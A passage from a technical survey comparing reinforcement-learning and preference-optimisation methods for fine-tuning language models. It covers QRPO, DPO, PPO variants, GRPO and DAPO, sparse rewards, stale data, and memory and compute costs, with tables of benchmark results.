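Z is the same for every prompt and needs no estimation. At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200 and β log Z is 0.77. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(q/β)/Z. This factor is 10 for the best response, 3.7 at the 90th percentile and 0.07 at the median. Only the top 23% of the reference policy's responses become more likely. In general, the best response becomes about 1/β times as likely, so β has a similar meaning whatever scale the original scores used.

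Training has two stages. The developer first samples some reference responses to each prompt and scores them. For each training response, the program then counts how many of these scores are no higher than its own, and uses the resulting quantile in the regression:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{QRPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\left(q(x,y) - \beta\log\!\left[\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)\right] - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

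The training responses can come from any source, including the reference policy itself, and the policy generates nothing during training.

QRPO still has to estimate the quantile, but this is a much easier problem. For a true quantile q and n reference responses, the standard error is √(q(1−q)/n), which is at most 0.16 for ten responses. This error still matters when β is small, because the regression divides the target by β to get a log-ratio. With 20 reference responses and a true quantile of 0.9, the standard error is 0.067, which changes the target probability by a factor of about 2 at β = 0.1 and about 800 at β = 0.01.

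More reference responses improved QRPO when the training responses came from the reference policy. When the training responses came from a stronger model, one to three reference responses were enough, because most of the training responses scored near the top of the reference distribution.

### QRPO against DPO, REBEL and SimPO

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* compares four offline methods, with 225 models trained for each. Of these, 216 were for chat, covering nine combinations of learning rate and β, six ways of preparing the data, two base models and two datasets. The other nine were for coding. REBEL, which trains on the difference between two scores, ran for a single round. The team chose each method's best model on validation prompts and reported its results on separate test prompts, which is more careful than much work in this area.

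The coding experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. The reward was the share of a problem's tests that a program passed. The model's average pass rate rose from 20.9% to 22.3% with SimPO, 26.1% with REBEL, 30.2% with DPO and 32.7% with QRPO.

These results favour QRPO, but they don't show that it won because it used more of the information in the score. REBEL used the exact score gap and still did worse than DPO, which used only the preference label. The final test covered only about 114 problems. The reported errors, about 1 percentage point for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO, come from sampling repeatedly from one trained model per method, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

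The chat results come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model acts as a judge and compares answers with those of a GPT-4 model. The table gives win rates in per cent, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Model and training data | Start | DPO | REBEL | SimPO | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 39.5 | 47.0 | 49.8 |
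| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.8 |

On Llama, QRPO clearly beats DPO and beats SimPO by a smaller margin. On Mistral, it beats SimPO by 0.4 points on one dataset and ties with both SimPO and DPO on the other. Without the length correction, DPO and SimPO both beat QRPO on Mistral with Magpie-Air.

The team also reports that QRPO and REBEL are less biased towards long answers than DPO and SimPO. For Llama trained on Magpie-Air, the implicit rewards of DPO and SimPO rose with length, while those of QRPO and REBEL did not. The team's explanation is that the reward model's designers had trained it to resist length bias, and that turning its scores into preferences lost this resistance. Results on UltraFeedback give some reason to doubt that QRPO is less biased. QRPO's Llama model won 65.6% of comparisons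 before the length correction and 49.8% after it, while DPO's win rate rose from 34.3% to 39.4%, so QRPO's answers were probably much longer.

### How absolute is QRPO's reward?

QRPO trains on one response at a time, but it gets each response's quantile by comparing its score with those of other responses. This is most obvious on Magpie-Air, where QRPO had only one reference response per prompt. Each training response therefore got a quantile of 1 if its score matched or beat the reference's, and 0 otherwise. That is nearly the same information as a preference label, though QRPO doesn't train on the second response. The good results on that dataset can't have come from fine detail in the scores.

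The chat experiments also weaken another argument for absolute targets, which is that positive targets keep QRPO from making good responses less likely, as DPO can. When the team tested QRPO on a preference dataset at β = 0.1, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. But both became less likely at β from 0.0001 to 0.01, a range that includes the 0.0003 to 0.003 used in the main chat experiments. At such small values, only a tiny fraction of reference responses have positive targets, so improvement depends on how the model generalises from being pushed away from the rest. The team saw some of these runs improve quickly and then deteriorate sharply, and considers the approach too risky for training a general-purpose model.

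Quantiles also discard the size of reward gaps. In the running example, the reference policy's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so A, B and C have quantiles of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. B was almost as good as A, but its reward falls from 0.9 to 0.5, while C's rises from 0 to 0.2. For β = 0.5, the optimal policy's probabilities change from 0.647, 0.318 and 0.035 to 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. A developer can apply a further function to the quantiles, such as one that makes them normally distributed, and still calculate Z. This lets the developer choose how the rewards are distributed, but it can't recover the original gaps.

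The example also needs a different formula for Z, because three possible scores don't produce a uniform distribution. The uniform formula gives 3.19, while the correct value is 4.81. With the wrong value, the target probability for A would be 1.16, which is impossible. When rewards take only a few values, the developer has to estimate how often each occurs and add up the terms:

$$Z(x) = \sum_i p_i \exp\!\left(\frac{q_i}{\beta}\right)$$

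Here p_i is the probability that a reference response earns the i-th reward, and q_i is that reward's quantile. The paper derives this version but leaves testing it to future work.

With pass-or-fail rewards, this version would increase the odds of passing least on the hardest problems. If the reference policy passes with probability p, a pass has a quantile of 1 and a fail has a quantile of 1 − p, so the gap between them is p. At β = 0.1, QRPO would multiply the odds of passing by 148 on a problem with a pass rate of 50%, but by only 1.1 on one with a pass rate of 1%. The quantile step seems unhelpful here, because the original 0-or-1 reward gives the same gap on every problem and its Z requires only an estimate of the pass rate.

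The main experiments also include no PPO, GRPO or DRO baseline. The paper omits DRO partly because it had no public implementation, and it lists a comparison with GRPO as an open question. The experiments show that an offline method can learn from scores and compete with pairwise offline methods, but they don't show whether it can match PPO on the same reward.

### How much data single scores require

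Even with a perfect baseline, one score for a long response contains little information about which parts were good. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies this problem for tasks with H steps and only one recorded score per attempt. Its algorithm estimates step rewards that add up to the recorded scores, then improves the policy while treating actions the dataset covers poorly with caution.

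If the goal is to maximize the total reward over H steps, the number of attempts needed to come within ε of the best policy grows as H⁴/ε². It also grows with how much more often the best policy takes some action than that action appears in the data. Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can improve on the H⁴/ε² rate, even when each action has a predictable result and the data cover the best policy well. Learning is therefore possible, but it takes more data than when every step has its own score.

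Scores have only a limited advantage over comparisons in this theory. When the dataset records only which of two attempts someone preferred, the guarantee depends on H and coverage in the same way as it does with scores, apart from factors that depend on the preference model. This result assumes Bradley–Terry labels, so it doesn't cover hard labels computed from scores.

Learning can take far more data when an attempt earns 1 only if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, as with a proof that one mistake invalidates. In the worst case, any offline method may need a number of attempts proportional to 2^H, where H is the number of steps, and 2^H exceeds a million at 20 steps. Other structure in a task can make learning easier. This lower bound applies however well the method handles Z(x), because the difficulty comes from the reward and the stored data.

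## What happens when rewards are sparse?

The term "sparse reward" covers two problems. Sometimes the reward arrives only at the end, as when a program checks the final answer to a long calculation, so it is hard to tell which tokens earned it. Sometimes few responses earn any reward, as when a model solves a programming problem once in a hundred attempts, so the reward doesn't distinguish between most attempts. Mathematics and programming often pose both problems, because a checker returns a single pass or fail after thousands of tokens.

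### Rewards that come only at the end

PPO can spread a late reward over tokens through generalised advantage estimation, which assigns credit based on changes in the critic's estimate of future reward. Suppose the critic predicts a 60% chance of success until the model writes a wrong sign, and 10% from then on. The final answer is wrong, so the reward is 0. At λ = 0, the wrong sign gets an advantage of −0.5, while the correct tokens before it get 0. GRPO would give every token in the response the same penalty. If this were the rejected response in DPO, training would also push down the probability of the correct steps, because the loss depends on the probability of the whole response.

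The critic's method works only if its forecasts are good, and critics set up in the usual way failed on long reasoning. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve competition problems by writing out long chains of reasoning. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With standard PPO, the responses soon became much shorter and accuracy fell. The model scored 5.6% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students.

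The team traces part of this failure to the usual practice of initialising the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model is trained to score complete responses, so it tends to give unfinished ones low scores. A critic should predict the reward that the finished response will earn. When it starts as a copy of a reward model, its predictions are too low at first and rise as the response nears its end, which makes almost every token look like an improvement.

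Suppose a four-token response earns a reward of 0.5. An accurate critic would forecast 0.5 before every token, so every advantage would be zero. A critic that instead forecasts 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 gives the tokens advantages of 0.37, 0.29, 0.20 and 0.10 at λ = 0.95. At λ = 1, these errors would only add noise. When λ is below 1, the advantage also includes forecasts made after the token, so a token earns credit just for making the response look more complete. This probably explains why the responses became shorter.

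The other fault is in the critic's training target, which λ also sets in standard PPO. The target mixes the final reward with the critic's own later forecasts. At the usual λ of 0.95, the final reward has almost no weight in the target for an early token. *VAPO* (2025) gives the weight at a distance of 100 tokens as 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, and chains of reasoning are often much longer than that. The rest of the target consists of forecasts that may be wrong.

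Yuan and colleagues fix both faults with value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). Before the main training, they freeze the policy, sample responses from it and train the critic to predict the rewards. During the main training, the critic uses λ = 1, so its target is the final reward. The policy's advantages still use a lower λ to limit noise.

With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 41.9% on AIME, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. VC-PPO's score fell to 29.4% when the policy and critic used the same λ. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. Responses no longer collapsed in length once the critic had preliminary training. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of preliminary training, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The team attributes the drop at 150 steps to overfitting.

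The best λ for the policy was 0.99, closely followed by 0.95, while λ = 1 gave only 29.4%. Ahmadian and colleagues had found the reverse on dialogue, where reward was highest at λ = 1. The two results may be compatible, because a lower λ in the dialogue experiments could have harmed the critic while helping the policy if it also changed the critic's targets. Noise also accumulates over more tokens in long reasoning.

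*VAPO* builds on VC-PPO and adjusts the policy's λ to the length of the response. A fixed λ of 0.95 gives most of its weight to changes in the forecast over roughly the next 20 tokens, whether the response has 100 tokens or 10,000. For a response of l tokens, *VAPO* uses

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

With α = 0.1, for example, λ is 0.9 for a 100-token response and 0.999 for a 10,000-token response, so most of the weight always falls within about a tenth of the response's length. The final reward still affects the training of early tokens mostly through the critic's predictions, so the method also keeps VC-PPO's fixes to the critic.

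Starting from the same 32-billion-parameter base model, VAPO scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME and standard PPO scored about 5. VAPO beat DAPO, a GRPO variant that, like GRPO, has no critic, by about 10 points. VAPO combines seven changes to PPO, several of them borrowed from DAPO, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the critic alone. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) accepts the results but raises theoretical doubts about whether a critic can predict accurately in symbolic reasoning and whether its advantage would carry over to unfamiliar problems.

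### Tasks with several turns

DPO needs no critic for a single-turn response because its derivation treats the whole response as one action with one reward. Tasks with several turns are harder. An agent on a website acts, receives a reply and acts again, and its *state* is everything in the exchange so far. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that each state has its own partition function, Z. Two attempts at the same task usually pass through different states, so subtracting one attempt's reward from the other's may not cancel every Z.

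What remains after the subtraction is luck. Let V(s) be β log Z at state s, with the rewards of later turns included, and let a_t be the agent's action at turn t. The total reward of an attempt is then

$$\sum_t r_t = \beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V(s_0) + \sum_{t\ge 1}\Big(V(s_t) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_t)\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1}\big]\Big)$$

V(s₀) cancels because both attempts start from the same task. The last sum measures how much better the website's replies turned out than the average reply to the same actions, which can differ between the attempts.

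Suppose an agent searches an online shop, and the site returns one of two pages at random. Every product on the good page earns a reward of 1, and every product on the bad page earns 0. The agent's choice of product doesn't affect the reward, so the optimal policy is the reference policy. But given one attempt on each page, DPO would raise the probability of the product chosen on the good page, because that attempt has the higher reward, and lower the probability of the product chosen on the bad page. PPO's critic receives the page as input, so it can forecast 1 for the good page and 0 for the bad one, which gives both choices an advantage of zero.

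The problem disappears if the same search always returns the same page, because the luck term is then zero and DPO can treat the attempt as one long response. Randomness in the environment therefore breaks the derivation more than the number of turns does.

Shi and colleagues get around the changing Z by altering the KL penalty. Their version penalises changes in how often the policy visits each combination of state and action, which leaves a single Z for the whole task. That Z still appears once per turn, so a three-turn attempt contains three copies of β log Z and a five-turn attempt contains five. Dividing each attempt's total by its length leaves one copy in each, and these cancel when the two attempts are compared. The full method also discounts later turns by a factor γ, and the result is a DPO loss with a weight on each turn. With γ = 0.9, the weights in a five-turn attempt are 1,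 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16.

As a side effect, the division builds into the loss an assumption that labellers compare average reward per turn. If a three-turn attempt and a five-turn attempt both end with a reward of 1, the shorter one counts as better. That may suit a shopping agent but not a task where extra checks are useful. Shi and colleagues report good results on simulated shopping, elementary science experiments and household tasks. They acknowledge that their loss only approximates the original objective, and say that no loss can optimise that objective exactly in multi-turn environments in general.

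### Rewards that few responses earn

A pass-or-fail check produces a preference pair only if at least one sampled response passes and at least one fails. If each response passes with probability p, the chance that n samples contain a usable pair is

$$P(\text{usable pair}) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

| Success rate | 2 samples | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 7.7% | 47% |
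| 10% | 18% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Very easy prompts are as unproductive as very hard ones, because failures at a 99% success rate are as rare as successes at 1%.

GRPO depends on the same odds of sampling a success, because every advantage is zero in a group whose responses all pass or all fail. But when a rare success appears, dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies its advantage. One success among 8 responses gets an advantage of 2.65, and one among 64 gets 7.94.

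PPO can learn from a single response, without comparing it to another. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.8 at the start and the response fails, the first token's advantage is −0.8 at λ = 1. PPO learns less from a failure on hard prompts. At a success rate of 1%, an accurate critic predicts 0.01, so a failure gives an advantage of only −0.01, while a success gives +0.99. A failure also doesn't show which alternative would have passed. PPO therefore depends heavily on rare successes, although with a good critic it can use a failed response to discourage the particular step that went wrong.

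If no response ever passes, none of these methods can make progress. DPO has no pairs to train on, GRPO's advantages are zero, and PPO's advantages become zero once its critic learns to predict failure. The developer can then change the task or the reward, for example by adding easier problems or giving partial credit for each unit test that passes, or get a correct solution from a person or a stronger model. DPO can pair that solution with one of the policy's failures. Standard PPO can't use it directly because it learns only from responses the policy has written, but the developer could use it for supervised fine-tuning before starting PPO.

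Some methods are designed to learn more from the successes that do occur. *VAPO* samples several responses to each prompt and adds a language-modelling loss on the correct ones. It also raises the upper limit of PPO's clip. With the usual ε of 0.2, the objective gives no incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 beyond 0.012, so an unusual step that led to a correct answer can become only slightly more common with each batch.

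DAPO instead keeps sampling until it has filled each batch with useful groups, those with both correct and incorrect responses. The extra sampling takes more compute, and prompts that the model never solves still contribute nothing. Lian used DAPO to train models on Countdown, an arithmetic game, and tested them on general reasoning benchmarks. The best overall results came with the extra sampling turned off. This is only one training task, but it suggests that replacing uninformative groups isn't always worthwhile.

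### The 2024 programming experiments

Some early evidence against DPO came from contest programming. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama models on two problem sets, APPS and CodeContests. For PPO, the reward was 10 if a program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise.

For CodeContests, the DPO training pairs came from correct and incorrect programs already in the dataset. The supervised 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the problems on the test used for the AlphaCode comparison. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2% and ordinary DPO to 0%. After one pass through the data, the DPO model was writing many meaningless fragments of code.

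On APPS, Xu and colleagues used only iterative DPO. The starting model wrote five programs per problem, and the tests determined which were correct. When all five failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with five attempts, for the easiest and hardest of the three difficulty levels.

| Model | Problems | Supervised fine-tuning | Iterative DPO | PPO |
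|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Introductory | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 7B | Competition | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 13B | Introductory | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 13B | Competition | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 34B | Introductory | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| 34B | Competition | 3.9 | 3.7 | 9.1 |

PPO helped the larger models most, more than doubling the 34-billion-parameter model's score on competition problems, but it did not improve the smallest model. Iterative DPO made every model worse, some slightly and others substantially. Both methods showed the same pattern on problems of middle difficulty.

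The comparison was uneven, since PPO trained for 16 passes through the prompts and DPO for only one. Xu and colleagues say they stopped DPO after one pass because its performance had already deteriorated, so more of the same training would probably not have helped. But PPO also kept generating new programs, while DPO used a much older set.

The substituted solutions made this worse on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all five samples fail 95% of the time, so most pairs for that problem would contain a preferred program from the dataset and a rejected one from the model. DPO can separate the two by style without learning what makes a program correct, and it may lower its loss most easily by making the model's own style of code less likely.

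An experiment in the paper's appendix supports this explanation. Xu and colleagues varied the reference policy for the 13-billion-parameter model on APPS. DPO solved 0.24% of problems when the reference was a pre-trained model that had not been fine-tuned on similar programs, and 12.8% when it was the fine-tuned model. PPO's results changed much less, from 13.8% to 15.1%. The reward was a pass-or-fail check in every case, so its form can't explain DPO's improvement.

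### The effect of fresh pairs

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested the effect of stale data more directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with known answers, and a program marked each response right or wrong. For DPO, they paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one. They varied how often the model that wrote the responses was updated to the latest weights. In offline DPO it was never updated, so all the pairs came from the starting model. In semi-online DPO it was updated every 10 or 100 training steps, and in online DPO after every step.

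The table gives accuracy in per cent on three sets of problems.

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO improved the model here by 6.3 points on Math500, compared with 11.3 for online DPO. GRPO and all the versions of DPO trained on fresher responses had similar scores. The reported errors, about 1.2 points on Math500 for these methods, come from sampling repeated answers from the trained models and don't include variation between training runs, so the small differences aren't a reliable basis for ranking the methods.

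Updating the response-writing model every 100 steps worked about as well as updating it after every step. Less frequent updates are useful because the program can generate many responses in parallel between them. The result also means that PPO may not need every response to come from the latest version of the model.

The semi-online and online DPO runs on mathematics also updated the reference policy, while the offline run kept it fixed, so some of the improvement could have come from allowing the model to move further from its starting point. A second experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, on general user requests, makes this less likely to be the main explanation. There, every version of DPO kept the same fixed reference policy, and a learned reward model scored the responses. On AlpacaEval 2, with one GPT-4 model as judge and a correction for length, offline DPO won 53.2% of comparisons,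 online DPO 83.1% and GRPO 75.2%.

The second experiment also showed no clear disadvantage from DPO discarding the size of the scores. GRPO used the reward model's scores directly, while online DPO used them only to choose the best and worst responses. Online DPO still did better on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark of user requests, it beat GRPO according to one judge and lost according to the other.

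For pass-or-fail rewards, a mixed pair loses even less information, because every success has the same score and so does every failure. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct response with every incorrect one, which lets DPO use the whole group as GRPO does. Neither this nor adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss made a substantial difference.

#### Stale data or the form of the reward?

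Stale data seems to explain most of DPO's weakness in these experiments. Performance rose when Lanchantin and colleagues kept the pairwise loss but used fresher responses. They also found that online DPO did about as well on mathematics as GRPO, which learns from individual scores. Ren and Xie proved similar guarantees for scores and Bradley–Terry comparisons, which also supports this explanation, at least for rewards that add up over steps.

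Stale data can come from different sources, however. The offline pairs in the mathematics experiments came from the same model that DPO then trained, while those for CodeContests came from programs that other people had submitted. This may help explain why offline DPO improved one model and ruined the other, although the experiments also differed in task, model size and settings.

The pairwise loss still contributes to the problem because it lets probability move to responses outside the dataset. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to the preferences also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise it. Their example is a policy that gives 90% of its probability to a response the reference policy never produces. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) also links the falling probabilities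 to the lack of a normalising term in DPO's loss, and proposes a penalty that keeps the total probability of the observed responses from drifting.

Fresh sampling lets DPO correct this fault. If probability moves to meaningless code, the model will write some of that code in the next round, and the tests will reject it. Training on a stored dataset does not expose the problem. In the online mathematics runs, the probabilities of the preferred responses did not fall substantially, and adding a loss to keep them from falling did not help.

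Hard labels are a less convincing explanation for DPO's failure on code. They push DPO towards an infinite reward gap, but PPO's target was nearly as extreme and PPO did not collapse. With a reward of 10 and β = 0.1, PPO's optimal policy multiplies the odds of a passing program against a failing one by e¹⁰⁰.

Online DPO can still fail. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference policy fixed on the mathematics task, the responses became very short and performance fell. Short responses had been more likely to be correct at the start, and training exaggerated that pattern. Responses also became much less varied as training continued, under both online DPO and GRPO. A model that writes nearly the same answer each time produces fewer groups with both right and wrong answers, so training can run out of pairs to learn from.

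The mathematics experiments also provide little evidence about very rare successes. The starting model solved 34% of the NuminaMath test problems, far above the 1% at which usable pairs become scarce. If every training problem had a 34% success rate, eight samples would contain a usable pair 96% of the time. But the team skipped about half the problems in each batch because the responses were all right or all wrong. Difficulty must therefore have varied widely, and the hardest problems probably contributed very little.

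The comparison also left out PPO with a critic, which could have an advantage on those hard problems because it can learn from failed responses and estimate which steps caused the failure. VC-PPO's lead of 6 to 10 points over GRPO on AIME suggests that this advantage can help with long reasoning if the critic works.

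## What does PPO cost in compute, stability and tuning?

PPO needs more memory than DPO mainly because it trains a critic, which can help it learn from sparse rewards. It takes longer mostly because it generates new responses during training, and it has more settings that a developer can get wrong. DPO needs much less compute, but the model can get worse while the loss is still falling.

### Memory

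Most developers train language models with the Adam optimiser and 16-bit arithmetic. Each trained parameter then takes about 16 bytes of memory: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for Adam's two running averages. A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 128 GB during training and 16 GB when frozen.

The figures in the table are for networks with 8 billion parameters each. They exclude activations, the intermediate results that a network stores while it processes text.

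| Method | Trained | Frozen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, critic | Reference policy, reward model | 288 GB |
| PPO with a rule-based reward | Policy, critic | Reference policy | 272 GB |
| GRPO or online DPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference policy, reward model | 160 GB |
| GRPO with a rule-based reward | Policy | Reference policy | 144 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference policy | 144 GB |
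| DPO with stored reference probabilities | Policy | None | 128 GB |

PPO needs 144 GB more memory than DPO, and the critic accounts for 128 GB of that. Being free to choose the reward adds little memory in itself, since GRPO with a unit test as its reward needs no more than DPO. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, needs only the 128 GB for the policy when the reward is rule-based, because its objective, as Lian writes it, has no KL penalty.

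These totals depend on the size of the networks. A 1-billion-parameter critic would lower PPO's total to 176 GB. A 70-billion-parameter reward model, the largest that Ivison and colleagues used, would instead raise it to 412 GB.

DPO can do without the reference policy during training because all the loss needs from that policy is its total log-probability for each stored response. These log-probabilities can be computed once and saved before training. Iterative DPO has to compute them for each round's new responses.

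Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces all these totals by freezing the original model and training small matrices added to its layers. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) used matrices of rank 64 on models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, that rank would give about 168 million trained parameters, which take 2.7 GB. Switching off the added matrices would turn the policy back into the reference policy, so DPO would fit in about 19 GB before activations, without a separate reference model. PPO would need about 53 GB with a LoRA critic and a full-size frozen reward model.

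### Running time

PPO looks like it needs only slightly more compute than DPO when measured in arithmetic operations. Running a network takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about 6. For each prompt, PPO generates a response (2), runs the reference policy, reward model and critic on it (6), and trains the policy and critic (12), for a total of 20. DPO runs the reference policy on two stored responses (4) and trains the policy on both (12), for a total of 16.

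Generation accounts for only a tenth of PPO's arithmetic, but Ivison and colleagues found that it took more than 95% of the training time. A model generates one token at a time, and the hardware must read all the weights from memory for each one, so a 1,000-token response takes 1,000 passes in sequence. A training step can process all the tokens of a finished response at once.

The paper's runs trained 13-billion-parameter models on about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts, using Google's TPUv3 chips. PPO took three days on 256 chips, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model first. That is about nine times as long as DPO, which took 9 hours. The paper does not give the number of chips used for DPO. Some of its runs used 128, and if DPO did too, the gap in chip-hours could be twice as large. DPO went through the data three times and PPO only once. However, DPO's 9 hours exclude writing and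 labelling the responses, which UltraFeedback already contained.

Much of the gap in training time between PPO and DPO comes from generating too few responses at a time. Each time the weights are read, they can be used for many responses, so generating 512 takes little longer than generating 64. Ivison and colleagues cut PPO's training time from 60 hours to 12 by generating larger batches. (Their appendix gives 60 hours for the standard run, not three days.) Including time for the reward model, PPO would then take about 2.4 times as long as DPO.

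The average benchmark score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, about the same as DPO's 61.0 on that dataset. A run with four responses to each of 256 prompts took 32 hours and scored 61.4. These differences may be mostly noise, because the paper elsewhere reports 62.2 for the standard configuration.

Larger batches also need more memory, because the model keeps intermediate results for every token it has read or written. For Llama-3.1-8B, these results take about 0.13 MB per token. Storing them takes about 17 GB for a batch of 64 prompt-response pairs, each 2,048 tokens long, and about 137 GB for a batch of 512.

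PPO also has to wait for its responses to be scored. A reward model adds little time, but compiling a program and running its tests might take a minute. Ivison and colleagues needed about 900 training steps, so a one-minute wait at every step would add 15 hours to each run.

A developer can score responses for DPO once and reuse the scores in later runs, whereas PPO requires new scores in every run. If the developer scores two responses per prompt for DPO, the first run requires twice as much grading as a PPO run with one response per prompt. Total grading is then equal after two runs and lower for DPO from the third, which matters when a developer is trying many settings.

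**Asynchronous training** reduces the waiting by having part of the hardware keep generating while the rest scores and trains on earlier responses. This helps most when response lengths vary. If 63 responses finish after 1,000 tokens and one runs to 10,000, a program that waits for the whole batch generates only that one response for nine-tenths of its generation steps. An asynchronous program can start new prompts during those steps.

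The disadvantage is that the policy trains on responses from slightly older versions of itself. Lanchantin and colleagues found that updating the response-writing model every 100 steps worked about as well for DPO as updating it every step. Older responses may cause more trouble for PPO because of its critic. When Ivison and colleagues generated 512 responses and trained on 64 at a time, the last 64 came from a policy seven updates old. Training became severely unstable if the critic's forecasts were equally old, because the critic was not learning fast enough to give reliable advantages. Recomputing the forecasts and token probabilities before each update solved the problem, even though the responses were still old.

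#### Is PPO 4 to 8 times as expensive?

Raheja and Pochhi estimate PPO's training cost at "4-8×" that of supervised fine-tuning and DPO's at 1.5 times, which makes PPO's cost about 2.7 to 5.3 times DPO's. They give no measurement for these figures in their survey and don't say whether they refer to time, hardware or arithmetic.

The range is plausible for an efficient implementation, but some runs exceed it. Ivison and colleagues' standard PPO run took about nine times as long as DPO. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger gap for Llama-3.1-8B on eight H100 GPUs. Two DPO-based methods took an hour each, while two PPO-based methods took 19 and 31 hours.

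Both PPO-based methods do more than an ordinary PPO run. The 19-hour method, Safe RLHF, uses a cost model as well as a reward model. The 31-hour method trains separate policies for helpfulness and harmlessness, then merges them. The comparison therefore overstates the time PPO takes with a single reward, though correcting for this probably wouldn't bring the ratio down to 5.

### Getting PPO to work

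PPO can also make a model worse if the developer sets it up badly. Xu and colleagues started with a basic version of PPO with a batch size of 64 and added three techniques one after another. The table shows the results for a 34-billion-parameter model on programming problems and a 7-billion-parameter model on dialogue. The APPS columns give the percentage of problems solved with five attempts, and the CodeContests column gives the percentage solved with 1,000. A reward model not used in training scored the dialogue.

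| Version | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 38.6 | 3.9 | 12.0 | 0.532 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 0.706 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1 | 4.6 | 15.4 | 0.716 |
| + large batches | 42.3 | 7.5 | 19.6 | 0.716 |
| + moving reference policy | 44.4 | 9.1 | 21.4 | 0.718 |

*Advantage normalisation* subtracts the average advantage in a batch and divides by the standard deviation. Xu and colleagues use rewards of 10 and 0. If 10% of attempts pass and the critic is accurate, a success has an advantage of +9 and a failure has −1. Normalisation changes these to +3 and −0.33, which keeps a single success from causing a very large update.

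Large batches matter because correct programs can be rare. If 1% of the model's programs are correct, a batch of 64 has a 47% chance of containing at least one. A batch of 512 has a 99% chance and contains about five correct programs on average.

A *moving reference policy* is updated gradually to follow the policy being trained. Xu and colleagues set its weights to an exponential moving average of the trained policy's weights, in which recent versions count more. The KL penalty then lets the policy move further from the supervised model it started from. This helps on hard tasks but changes the objective, which no longer requires the policy to stay close to that model.

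In the table, advantage normalisation added 20.1 points on introductory problems and large batches added 4.2, although Xu and colleagues credit large batches with the biggest improvement. They added the techniques in a fixed order, so the results also can't show how much each would have helped alone.

The basic version represents PPO poorly. Ivison and colleagues compared five open implementations on eight design choices, and advantage normalisation was the only technique they all shared. Basic PPO also did nearly as well as the full version on dialogue. The ablation therefore shows that PPO without standard precautions can fail badly on pass-or-fail programming rewards, but it doesn't show that PPO usually makes models worse.

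#### The settings

These are the main PPO settings in the two studies.

| Setting | Ivison and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Responses per batch | 64 | 512 |
| Training steps per batch | 1 | 4 |
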